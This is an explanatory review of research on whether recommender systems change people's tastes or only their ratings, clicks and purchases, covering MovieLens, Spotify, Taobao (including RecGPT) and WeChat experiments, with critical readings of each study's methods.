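The simulations had to assume how people's tastes change. For films, television and music, a few researchers have instead asked people how much they liked something, sometimes minutes after they watched it. Most research on these services still relies on what people play. For instance, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used viewing data to separate the effect of Netflix's recommendations from the appeal of the titles.

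A star rating comes closer to liking, though it mixes several things. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write a person's rating of a film as a sum of four parts:

rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generous the person is with stars, τ is how well the film suits the person, and ε is noise that varies by occasion, such as mood, company and the difficulty of turning an experience into stars. A change in taste is a change in τ. An influence that changes only the number a person enters belongs in ε, and its effect should disappear when the person rates the film again without it.

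### False predicted ratings

MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, shows members a predicted rating for each film. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) falsified some of these predictions. In one experiment, members re-rated films while the site displayed a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating. In another, members rated films for the first time, and some saw predictions that were too high or too low.

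In both experiments, ratings moved towards the displayed number. Some members switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. Random wavering does not explain these changes well, because members who re-rated films without seeing a prediction were highly consistent. But all the members had watched the films some time before, so a false number could change what they remembered or reported, but not their experience of watching.

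To remove the role of memory, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, had people rate things immediately after experiencing them. In their first laboratory experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most were told that a recommender had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5, regardless of their tastes. A second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender to pick a show for each person, then showed them its actual prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. In the third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that were wrong by up to 1.5 stars.

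The table compares the highest and lowest predictions in each experiment, which were always 3 stars apart.

| What people rated | People compared | Gap between average ratings, in stars | Pull per star of false prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, prediction shown before viewing | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, prediction shown after viewing | 57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, prediction shown before viewing, recommender described as in early development | 60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
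| A show picked by a real recommender | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 61 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Ratings shifted by less than the error in the prediction, but the shift was large for a 5-star scale on which most ratings fall near the middle. For jokes, the shift grew steadily with the error. Accurate predictions had no visible effect in the second experiment, where ratings were 0.13 stars above the system's real prediction when participants saw it and 0.14 stars above when they did not.

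This pull can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system predicts 4 stars for a joke that someone would otherwise give 3. With a pull of 0.35 per star, she gives it 3.35, so the measured error is 0.65 stars instead of 1. Her rating then goes into the data for later predictions.

### A changed rating or a changed taste

Adomavicius and colleagues varied when people saw the false prediction to find out at what point it influences their ratings. If a low prediction makes the episode less enjoyable, it should have a larger effect on people who see it before watching. The effect was slightly larger for them, at 0.70 stars against 0.55, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the prediction probably influences people when they decide on a rating, not while they watch.

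This suggests a change in what people reported rather than in how much they enjoyed what they watched. But each group had only about 30 people. The published averages and spreads imply a margin of error of about 0.65 stars either way on the 0.15-star difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on enjoyment.

They also tested whether any number would have the same effect. When they described the recommender as being in an early stage of development, the effect fell to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. People therefore seem to treat a prediction as evidence of how much they like something, at least when they trust its source. Someone who can't decide between 3 stars and 3.5 may reasonably rely on a system that supposedly predicts her taste well.

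Adomavicius and colleagues describe preferences as "constructed", meaning that people work out how much they like something when asked. If so, viewers may have no finished judgement that they could misreport. A second rating a month later, made without seeing a prediction, could still show whether the prediction had changed how much viewers liked something or only the rating they gave, but the experiments did not include one. The effect they measured lasted at least minutes, and nobody knows whether it lasted longer.

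There are some reasons to expect this influence to fade. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found a related effect on MovieLens and another site, where people tended to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one. The effect weakened as the number of ratings in between grew, though it came from the person's own earlier rating, not from a recommender. Members in the 2003 experiments were also less satisfied when the predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, said that a deceptive system gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. If the influence depends on trust, a recommender that keeps exploiting that trust should gradually lose its influence.

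### Being shown a film and learning about it

A recommendation draws a person's attention to a film and also signals that they will probably like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these two effects in a six-month field experiment on MovieLens in 2021. They analysed 1,006 members, all of whom had rated more than 100 films before the experiment began.

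For each member, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly assigned one film to control, one to exposure only and one to recommendation. In a regular survey, they showed the member a film's title and poster and asked how she expected to rate it and how certain she was. The survey included exposure-only films. Recommended films could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the site's home page, next to a predicted rating. The researchers kept control films out of both.

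These are the shares of films that members watched, from the groups of three in which at least one film had actually appeared in a survey or recommendation:

| Treatment | Share watched |
|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.2% |

On these figures, being shown a film accounts for only a tenth of the increase. That fraction depends on how the researchers counted viewing, which MovieLens can't observe because it does not host films. The table uses their stricter measure, which counts a film as watched only if the member reported a viewing date or rated the film after marking it as unwatched. When the researchers counted every new rating, being shown a film added 1.1 percentage points and having it recommended added a further 1.3. The two measures may differ partly because the survey also collected ratings of films that members had watched long before.

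Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work largely by informing people. Members were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. Recommending a film also increased the chance that a member opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, but exposure alone did not.

The direct evidence on beliefs is weaker. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on a member's expected rating or certainty. It had an effect only when members were unsure to begin with, and even at the top of the uncertainty scale, the estimates imply that the expected rating moved only about 0.055 stars closer to the site's prediction.

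The 0.055-star rise in expected ratings is too small to explain the rise in viewing. An expected rating one star higher went with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the chance of watching, so 0.055 stars would add less than a tenth of a point. The gain in certainty would add about as much again, whereas recommendation added 1.8 points. The surveys may not have captured larger changes in belief among the people whom a recommendation persuaded most, because films that they went on to watch dropped out before the next survey. The home page may also be a better advertisement than a survey question. A film among eight top picks gets a different kind of attention from one in a questionnaire, so the exposure-only treatment probably understates the effect that displaying a film can have.

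The experiment measured exposure, behaviour and belief. It did not test whether a recommendation made anyone like a film more after watching it, or like that kind of film more in general.

### How much of a rating comes from the person

MovieLens later asked its members in general a similar question. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how the site collected their expectations about films they had not seen. Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with later ratings. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts, and only 551 of the 26,020 guesses were followed by a usable rating at least a day later.

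The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The site's own predictions had a correlation of 0.34. Better recommenders, which the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings, reached between 0.54 and 0.59. These were about as good as the members at ranking one person's films, but worse at predicting how much that person would like a particular film.

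This suggests that the influence found in the false-rating experiments is limited. MovieLens shows members its predictions, and if these largely determined the ratings members entered, predictions and ratings should match much more closely than 0.34. People's ratings also reflect their own preferences, a good part of which they have before they see the film.

However, members might have rated films to agree with their own earlier guesses. Chen and colleagues checked for this using films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen, presumably because they had forgotten them. The correlation between the new guesses and the old ratings, which the new guesses could not have influenced, was 0.67. Faint memories of the films may have raised the correlation, but it still suggests that much of a person's taste in films lasts for years on a site full of recommendations. It doesn't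 rule out slower changes, or larger ones among people who rate few films.

### Podcasts and songs on Spotify

Spotify can experiment on far more people, but its main studies measure listening, not liking. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned users to podcast recommendations with or without personalisation. The recommendations were designed only to get people to play more podcasts. Holtz and colleagues report in a later version that the experiment covered about 900,000 users in 17 countries.

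Users with personalised recommendations played more podcasts, but each of them heard a narrower range, while the range across all users grew. For example, a general list might lead two listeners to play the same three kinds of show, while personalised lists might lead one to football and comedy and the other to history and science. Each would then hear two kinds instead of three, but together they would hear four. Barlacchi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a simulated online shop, with more variety for each customer and less overall, so neither pattern holds for all recommenders.

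Similarly, Spotify users listen to less varied music when they follow recommendations than when they pick songs themselves, and users whose listening becomes more varied over time also start choosing more of their music themselves. Those with varied listening are more likely to stay with the service and to become paying subscribers. These are associations, and people who want variety may search for it themselves. In a randomised experiment, recommendations were more effective for listeners with narrow habits, which gives a company that wants more plays a reason to target recommendations at those listeners.

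These findings all concern what people play, but two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring taste. Reusch, Bomnüter and Ellersdorfer (2026) surveyed 129 people aged 25 to 34 and found that those who valued Spotify's recommender more also reported that their musical taste had widened more. The influence could run either way, since people who discover a favourite band through the app have good reason to value its recommender.

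*The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement* (Lee and Johar, 2026) reports eleven experiments involving platforms such as Spotify and TikTok. People who did not strongly identify with a field such as music enjoyed content more when they thought it was tailored to them, and became more willing to talk about the field. Believing that a song was tailored to them can apparently increase the enjoyment people report, much as seeing a high predicted rating does. This is a reason for researchers studying taste to hide the source of a recommendation when they ask people how much they liked the recommended item.

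### Too much of the same thing

Liking can also change just because people hear something often. Samsun Knight published a mathematical model of this effect in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* and describes it in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026). In the model, a listener needs several encounters with an unfamiliar style before she enjoys it. Her enjoyment peaks at moderate familiarity and then declines as the style goes stale.

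A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a recommender. Suppose that enjoyment of any genre depends only on how many times someone has heard it before:

| Times heard before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A listener has heard funk three times and has never heard hip-hop. A recommender that always picks the genre she will enjoy most next plays funk six times in a row, because even stale funk scores 3 and a first hearing of hip-hop scores only 2. Her enjoyment adds up to 30. Playing each genre three times would bring the total to 33 and leave her at the point where she enjoys hip-hop most. But if the company had run a trial and stopped it after two plays, hip-hop would have scored 6 and funk 15, and the company would have dropped hip-hop.

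Knight calls this problem myopia. Platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, while tastes in music develop over years. A second problem arises when a platform treats enjoyment as a fixed quality of the music and ignores how its own recommendations make a style familiar or stale. Its predictions can then become very accurate, because it keeps creating the conditions it predicts, while listeners grow less satisfied. In the model, moderate prediction error makes listeners better off in the long run because the platform recommends overplayed styles less often and unfamiliar ones more often. Too much error harms listeners because the recommendations then carry too little information.

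Part of Russell's concern was that a system would look far ahead, but the recommender in Knight's model fails its listeners because it doesn't look far enough ahead to let new tastes form.

Knight deduced this result from assumptions and did not measure it. Psychologists have found in experiments on aesthetic response that enjoyment rises and then falls with repeated exposure, but this does not establish how quickly either happens on a streaming service. The case for noisier recommendations depends on that speed. If a style takes two hearings to appreciate and two hundred to go stale, listeners lose little enjoyment by getting accurate recommendations. A platform could find out by giving a random group of listeners less accurate recommendations for several years and periodically asking them and a comparison group to rate the same unfamiliar songs.

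## Taobao: shopping with and without personal data

Shopping records may be better evidence of what people want than plays or clicks, because buying something costs money and trying another song on a music subscription doesn't. Alibaba, which owns Taobao, took part in an experiment that removed personalisation for some of its customers.

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 555,800 customers of a platform described as the largest e-commerce platform in China, a description that fits Taobao. Three of the five authors, Chunxiao Li, Kaifu Zhang and Jun Xu, worked at Alibaba, and a 2020 version of the paper lists Zhe Yuan there too. Alibaba had an interest in the result because the experiment imitated a law against using personal data in recommendations.

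### One day without personal data

The companion paper *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. The experiment took place on a summer day in 2019 with no major promotions. The researchers randomly selected people who opened the app and looked at the homepage recommendations, then randomly split them into two equal groups. The same algorithm made recommendations for both groups. For one group, it used each customer's demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases, along with data on products and sellers. For the other, it used only the product and seller data, so it recommended whatever was popular at the time.

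CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, reports that without personal data, the number of products shown on the homepage fell from 4 million to around 280,000, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the recommended slots.

The mix of products also changed. The averages that Yuan and colleagues published imply that, without personalisation, furniture and groceries rose from about 15 of the 117 items a customer saw to about 65 of 78. (These categories are broad, and include pillows, tableware and rubbish bags.) The feed without personalisation was therefore not varied. The personalised feed was also lopsided, but in a different way. For nine in ten customers, about 46 items came from the one category they had clicked on most in the previous month without buying anything.

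The next table gives the averages per customer. The search engine worked in the same way for both groups.

| | Homepage, with personal data | Homepage, without | Search, with personal data on the homepage | Search, without | Change in homepage and search combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items seen | 116.9 | 77.9 | 120.1 | 128.6 | −13% |
| Clicks | 5.28 | 0.87 | 4.94 | 5.25 | −40% |
| Orders | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.106 | 0.114 | −9% |
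| Spending, in the paper's units | 1.36 | 0.26 | 9.11 | 9.69 | −5% |

Without personal data, clicks on the homepage fell by 84%, orders by 86% and spending by 81%. Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) reports the last figure as "an 81% decline in purchases", but it covers only purchases through the homepage recommendations. With personal data in use, these made up 13% of spending across the homepage and search. Spending across both fell by about 5%, but this figure is uncertain because the margin of error on search spending alone is larger than the fall. The 9% fall in orders is much more certain.

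Customers partly made up for the worse recommendations by searching more. The extra searching replaced 39% of the lost orders and about 53% of the lost spending, but only 7% of the lost clicks. Many of the lost clicks seem to have been on products that people would look at if shown them but would not search for. It also seems that some sales credited to personalisation would have happened without it. For example, if someone looks at a pair of boots on Monday and buys them on Tuesday when the homepage shows them again, the recommender gets credit for a purchase that the customer might otherwise have made by searching.

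### Which sellers and customers lost most

On the homepage, small and medium-sized sellers lost 54% of their views and 90% of their sales by value, according to CKGSB. Leading sellers lost 27% of their views and 79% of their sales, so they got a larger share of a much smaller total. Their 79% loss contradicts the claim in USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) that the restriction did not significantly affect large, well-known merchants.

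Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns. Although the system has less data on newer customers, their activity may have fallen so much because they are worse at finding things for themselves. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better to the change.

### What one day can show

The experiment is strong evidence that personalisation has a large effect on what people buy through the homepage. It does not show that personalisation changes what they want, since the fall came within hours, when the products shown on it changed.

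The study also cannot show whether personalisation left customers better off. It measured views, clicks, orders and spending, but an order may be for something useful or something the buyer later regrets. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, a field experiment on another shopping website, found some evidence that recommendations helped people find lower prices and products that suited them better.

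A permanent ban could have larger or smaller effects than the one-day test. Yuan and colleagues point out that a platform would redesign its recommender and that customers would adapt or shop elsewhere. Alibaba had no reason to perfect a recommender that didn't use personal data for a one-day test, so a company that had to rely on one could probably do better. The customers were also chosen at random, and people who choose to switch personalisation off, as users in China now can, may miss it less.

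### Seeing pillows and searching for pillows

The surge in furniture and groceries let the researchers test whether showing people more of something makes them look for it. Customers without personalisation saw about 27 more furniture items on the homepage and then viewed about two more in search, a rise of 26%. Their grocery views in search also rose by 26%.

People with no particular interest in these categories also searched for them more, and their searches became vaguer. The share whose first query named only a general type of product rose from 18.8% to 21.2%. Yuan and colleagues call this "demand formation", meaning that people develop a new demand while browsing.

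Clothes followed a different pattern. The homepage showed 91% fewer of them, and customers viewed 9% more in search. Across the categories that the homepage cut back, people searched more only in their own favourite category, where they typed slightly longer, more specific queries. They seem to have known what they wanted and searched for it.

The furniture result comes closer than the sales figures to showing an effect on preferences, because both groups used the same search engine. But a shopper may respond to what she sees without acquiring a new taste. She may see rubbish bags and remember that she has run out, or learn that a pillow costs less than she thought. The one-day experiment also could not show whether any new demand lasted.

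### Echo chambers among Taobao users

A one-day experiment cannot detect a slow narrowing of interests. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (Ge, Zhao et al., 2020) examines Taobao's logs from January to May 2019 for such narrowing. It defines an echo chamber as the strengthening of a person's existing interests through repeated exposure to similar items. Three of the seven authors worked at Alibaba, and a fourth was an intern there.

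Ge and colleagues compared "followers", who clicked something on at least 80% of the recommendation pages they saw, with "ignorers", who did so on at most 20%. They set aside the first two months of logs, then used a model to turn each product into a list of numbers, with similar products close together. The average of the products in a block of 100 clicks or 10 purchases represented a person's interests at that time. The researchers compared each person's first and last blocks.

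One test grouped people into clusters by their early clicks and measured how well the same clusters fitted their late clicks. The fit worsened by an average of 48.4 points for followers and 51.0 for ignorers, which the researchers took as a sign that followers' interests had stayed more clustered. But they used around 24 clusters for followers and around 20 for ignorers, and the fit worsens less when there are more clusters. In their figures for 20 clusters in both groups, the fit worsened more for followers (52.2 points) than for ignorers (50.7). This test gives little support for an echo chamber in clicks.

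In a more convincing test, the researchers clustered the early and late clicks separately and compared the two groupings on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Followers scored 0.099 and ignorers 0.077, and followers still scored higher when the number of clusters was equal. But both scores are low, so most people's clicks changed a good deal in three months whether or not they followed recommendations. For purchases, the scores were almost identical, at 0.065 and 0.064.

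The recommendations shown to followers became slightly more alike. The average distance between recommended items fell by 0.6%, from 1.0945 to 1.0882, while for ignorers it did not measurably change. Ge and colleagues report extremely small p-values for differences like these, but they calculated them from 50 overlapping samples of the same users, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

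They conclude that the recommender reinforced followers' interests by narrowing what they saw. The data fit another explanation equally well. People with steady tastes are easier to predict, so they get recommendations they like, click on them and end up in the follower group. Followers also get many of their clicks from the feed, so a steadier feed would produce steadier clicks even if their tastes were no steadier than anyone else's. The researchers suggest that purchases changed differently because budgets limit what people can buy. Another possible reason is that the feed affected casual browsing but had little effect on what people wanted enough to pay for.

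### The diversity paradox

In the "diversity paradox", each person buys a wider range of products while total demand concentrates on fewer of them. Suppose Ann buys tea four times, Bo buys soap four times and Cy buys rope four times. A recommender then suggests coffee to all three, and each replaces two of their usual purchases with it. Each person now buys two products instead of one, but coffee makes up half of the twelve purchases, whereas tea, soap and rope each made up a third before.

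The simulated online shop that Barlacchi and colleagues built in 2025 produced this pattern. The broadening came mainly from medium and heavy buyers, and light buyers hardly changed. Customers became more alike under some algorithms but not others.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, casts doubt on half of the paradox. The researchers simulated two years of shopping by 1,021 Amazon customers and of listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They tried eight recommenders and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. At the end, people who followed recommendations more often generally had more diverse consumption, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. But everyone's consumption became less diverse over the two years.

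An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose diversity falls from 50 to 40 for people who never follow recommendations and from 60 to 50 for people who always do. A comparison at the end would suggest that the recommender increases diversity by 10 points, although diversity fell by 10 points in both groups.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume. But they report this narrowing at every rate of following recommendations that they tested, including zero, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. Another likely cause is a rule, kept from the 2025 simulation, that draws many of people's independent choices from their own past purchases.

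The measure of individual diversity is also open to question. The researchers used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to measure how evenly a person's purchases were spread over the products they had bought. Someone who buys only coffee, ten times, scores 0 and counts as perfectly diverse, while someone who buys coffee eight times, tea once and soap once scores 0.47 and counts as less diverse. The researchers note that one algorithm on Last.fm improved the score by spreading people's listening more evenly over music they already knew, without real exploration.

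The evidence that total demand becomes more concentrated is stronger, at least for shopping. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. When people followed recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, and purchases of an electrical outlet fell by 86%. The changes on Last.fm were small.

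Alibaba's experiment is compatible with the simulations, even though personal data spread its recommendations over many more products. The experiment compared personalised recommendations with a list of popular products, while the simulations compared following recommendations with choosing for oneself. Personalisation can easily spread demand more widely than a bestseller list and still concentrate it more than people's own choices would.

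### RecGPT

Taobao's recommender has changed a lot since these studies. In *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's engineers say that conventional recommenders "learn clicks from clicks" and so reinforce filter bubbles. Their alternative, RecGPT, uses language models to work out why someone is shopping. It runs in "Guess What You Like", the recommendations on Taobao's homepage.

The average Taobao user has more than 37,000 recorded actions, too many for a language model to process easily. So the system keeps only the more deliberate ones, such as purchases, searches, saved items and detailed reading of a product page, and compresses them. It leaves out ordinary clicks because they are too noisy. One language model uses this history to write a short description of the person's interests, and another uses the description to suggest kinds of products the person may want next. A retrieval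 system finds matching products based on these suggestions and the behaviour of similar users, and the usual ranking follows. A third language model writes explanations for the recommendations.

The engineers have since released two new versions. They tested the second for two weeks against the first, with 1% of Taobao's traffic in each group, according to *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025). They say they measured "long-term retention" as well as short-term engagement, but two weeks is a short time for that. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes the third version, which costs less than half as much computing power to run as the second. These are the main published gains for the first and third versions:

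| | First version, compared with the earlier recommender | Third version, compared with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | +6.33% | +1.00% |
| Product pages viewed | +9.47% | +1.28% |
| Time spent | +4.82% | – |
| Diversity of categories clicked | +6.96% | – |
| Value of sales | – | +3.97% |

The gains are small compared with the 75% fall in click-through rate when Alibaba removed personal data altogether, but a 4% rise in sales is a lot of money on a page that serves hundreds of millions of people a day.

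The engineers present the rise in category diversity as evidence that RecGPT breaks through information bubbles. It at least suggests that better predictions need not narrow what people click on. But people also viewed 9.47% more product pages, and people who look at more products tend to come across more categories. And although RecGPT starts from a person's intentions, the engineers still judge it here by clicks, time and sales. Those figures would probably improve whether the system got better at understanding people's intentions or at tempting them.

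The third version also keeps a written memory of each shopper, which it updates every two months. One example describes a "dedicated fan" of a K-pop girl group who preorders albums, collects merchandise and goes to concerts. In another, the system revises its description of a parent whose purchases have moved from products for babies under six months to toys and walkers. It also adds an entry when a shopper becomes a pet owner.

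These updates help the recommender keep up with people's lives, but they don't record why people changed. In another example, a home cook who used to buy budget-friendly gadgets has "shifted toward premium cookware". She may have had a pay rise, or spent two months looking at expensive pans on Taobao's homepage. The memory lists her preferences, favourite brands and periods of activity, with links to some of her past actions, but it doesn't record what the homepage had been showing her.

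## WeChat: articles chosen by an algorithm or by friends

People found things to read through friends long before recommender systems existed, so friends are a natural comparison for an algorithm. In WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent, the Top Stories channel shows some articles chosen by an algorithm and others that the user's contacts have endorsed by tapping a "wow" button. *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* (2021) explains that opening an article is private, while a "wow" is visible to the user's direct contacts.

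In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang and Ji (2025) report a field experiment on this channel that ran from 14 to 27 January 2022 with 2,141,267 users. They randomly split the users into three groups of about 714,000. The first group got articles from the algorithm, which WeChat tunes for clicks, likes and retention. The second got articles that their friends had endorsed, newest first, with the friends' names visible. The third also got articles endorsed by friends, but with the names hidden. When the endorsed articles ran out, WeChat filled the rest of the feed in both friend groups with articles from the algorithm.

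### Two measures of novelty

Huang and Ji measured how new an article was to a user by comparing it with what the user had opened on WeChat in the month before the experiment. WeChat assigns each article one of 60 main topics, such as education, religion or society. On the first measure, "non-redundancy", an article scores 1 if the user had opened nothing on its topic that month and 0 otherwise.

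The second measure, "marginal diversity", is the amount of variety that the article would add to the month's reading. It uses Shannon entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the user's articles on topic i. H is 0 if all the articles are on one topic, and rises as the reading spreads more evenly over more topics.

Suppose a user opened six articles about sport and two about health, which gives an H of 0.56. The table shows how one more article would change H.

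| Topic of the next article | Non-redundancy | New value of H | Marginal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Health | 0 | 0.64 | +0.07 |
| Religion | 1 | 0.85 | +0.29 |

### What people saw and what they opened

Articles shown to the friend groups were slightly more likely to be on a topic new to the reader than those shown to the algorithm group, by 1.26% when names were visible and 1.31% when names were hidden. But among the articles people opened, those in the algorithm group were 2.82% more likely to be on a new topic than those in the hidden-name group. Huang and Ji do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative differences.

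The second measure showed the same pattern. On average, an article displayed to the algorithm group added 0.0016 less diversity than one displayed to the hidden-name group, but an article the algorithm group opened added 0.0051 more than one the hidden-name group opened. Both differences are small. In the example above, swapping a sport article for one about religion raises the score by 0.32, so a gap of 0.0051 equals one such swap in about sixty opened articles.

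Users in every group preferred familiar topics. The odds of a user clicking on an article were 0.518 times as high if its topic was new to them, after adjustment for the article's popularity, its position and some facts about the user. For example, if an article on a familiar topic has a 10% chance of a click, a comparable one on a new topic has about a 5.4% chance.

The published regressions without such adjustments imply these click rates:

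| Articles displayed | Familiar topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm group | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Friend group, names visible, with top-ups | 15.9% | 9.2% |
| Friend group, names hidden, with top-ups | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Friends' articles only, names visible | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| Friends' articles only, names hidden | 12.0% | 5.2% |

Friends can show people slightly more new topics and still leave them reading slightly fewer, because click rates differ between the algorithm group and the hidden-name group. If each feed displayed 100 articles on familiar topics and 100 on new ones, the algorithm group would open about 27 articles, with 38% on new topics. The hidden-name group would open 25, with 36% on new topics.

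The top-ups hide much of the difference between friends and the algorithm. Friends' own articles seem to account for 7.5 million of the 65.4 million displays in the two friend groups, or about 12%. If the other 88% resembled what the algorithm group saw, friends' own articles were about 11% more likely to be on a new topic, rather than 1.3%. Huang and Ji therefore treat their comparisons with the algorithm group as lower bounds. They also repeated the analysis on users who were likely to have friends sharing articles and found similar results.

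### What a friend's name adds

The two friend groups differed only in whether users could see who had endorsed an article. With names visible, the click rate on friends' articles rose from 5.2% to 5.7% for new topics and from 12.0% to 12.7% for familiar ones. The articles people opened were 0.68% more likely to be on a new topic. Seeing names made people aged 60 and over relatively more willing to try new topics, but had no detectable effect of this kind on people under 30.

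*AI versus Friends in Recommending Online Content* (2023), a seminar abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the algorithm led to a higher click rate and more reading time, while friends' recommendations led to more sharing and brought more people back to the platform. The choice of articles explained most of the differences in clicks, reading time and sharing, and seeing friends' names helped to bring people back. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but a company's choice between the two feeds would depend on whether it judged them by clicks or by return visits.

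People don't seem to give much weight to whether a recommendation comes from a person or a machine. Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, showed 1,021 people a social media post about "digital immortality", the use of chatbots or avatars to imitate the dead. Some saw the post labelled as a social, algorithmic or popular recommendation, and others saw it without such a label. The labels did not change how common or acceptable people thought it was to discuss the issue or act on it. Geber and Stahel also cite a meta-analysis of 121 experiments that found no clear difference in influence between AI systems and humans. The algorithm's advantage in clicks on WeChat therefore probably came from its choice of articles.

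### Whether the results count against filter bubbles

Huang and Ji conclude that their findings challenge the idea that algorithms create filter bubbles. But the worry about information cocoons concerns what people see, and the algorithm narrowed that slightly. They base their conclusion on what people opened, and the higher novelty there could have several explanations besides broader reading.

Both measures can fail to detect that a person's reading has narrowed, because they compare each article with the month before the experiment and not with the other articles the person opened during it. If the sport fan in the example opened ten articles about religion in those two weeks and nothing else, each would score 1 for non-redundancy and 0.29 for diversity. Holtz and colleagues instead calculated the entropy of the categories of all the podcasts a person played during their two-week Spotify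 experiment. Among people who played any podcasts, entropy was 11.51% lower for those with personalised recommendations.

A topic counted as new may be an old interest that did not appear in the previous month's record. Users had opened an average of only 12.5 articles that month, and a topic that makes up 5% of someone's reading has about an even chance of being absent from so few. WeChat's algorithm uses a large store of past behaviour, so it may have been better than friends at finding these old interests.

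The averages for opened articles also depend on which users opened any. Holtz and colleagues warn that their entropy comparison is not causal, because personalisation similarly changed which people played podcasts at all. WeChat's algorithm raised the click rate, and if many of the extra clicks came from occasional readers with few topics on record, almost anything they opened would count as new. Average novelty would then rise without anyone reading more broadly.

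A variety of topics also doesn't guarantee a variety of viewpoints, since someone can read about education, religion and health and meet the same opinions in all three. The 60 topic categories are rather broad, too. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) cites earlier research in which variety across broad categories hid a narrowing within them.

Tencent has an interest in the result and close ties to the research. Huang is a consultant to Tencent and has worked with the company since 2015, according to her university profile, HKU Business School's *Shan Huang*. A non-disclosure agreement restricts access to the data, so outsiders can't easily check the alternative explanations. However, Huang and Ji did publish the result about exposure, which is less flattering to Tencent. They presented the study at a conference in July 2024 as *Algorithmic vs. Friend-based Recommendations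 in Shaping Novel Content Engagement*, and Huang's profile lists no journal version or longer follow-up.

The experiment is still strong evidence against the simple worry that an algorithm tuned for engagement quickly confines people to the topics they already read. Over two weeks, WeChat's algorithm confined users to familiar topics no more than their friends did. Nobody asked users afterwards what they would choose from the same set of articles, so the experiment does not show whether either feed changed their tastes.

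### Longer studies of friends and algorithms

Non-randomized studies of other platforms mostly find that people's interests are broader when more of what they see comes from their social connections.

*Algorithmic impacts on social media* (Li, 2020) compared how users' behaviour changed on two Chinese microblogging sites, Sina Weibo and Tencent Weibo. After ranking algorithms were introduced, users consumed less diverse content and less content that challenged their views. A seminar abstract on the same work, *The Filter Bubble Effect of Algorithmic Ranking on Social Media*, adds that the narrowing grew over time, which a two-week experiment could miss. The evidence on challenging views is indirect because it relies on users' posts becoming less negative in tone. Other changes on only one of the sites could also have affected the comparison.

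The question-and-answer site Zhihu made the opposite change in 2012, when it stopped recommending content by the topics a user followed and started using the activity of the user's social connections (HKUST, 2024). Users' interests became less concentrated, and popular topics gained fewer subscribers than unpopular ones (HKUST, 2024). Ziwei Cong, one of the researchers, says in McDonough School of Business' *The Edge* that users formed about 15% more social ties because of the change but subscribed to roughly 20% fewer questions. She adds that the change exposed users more to what their followers read, and that followers tend to have stronger niche interests. An algorithm made the recommendations both before and after the change, so the breadth of a feed depends partly on which data the algorithm uses.

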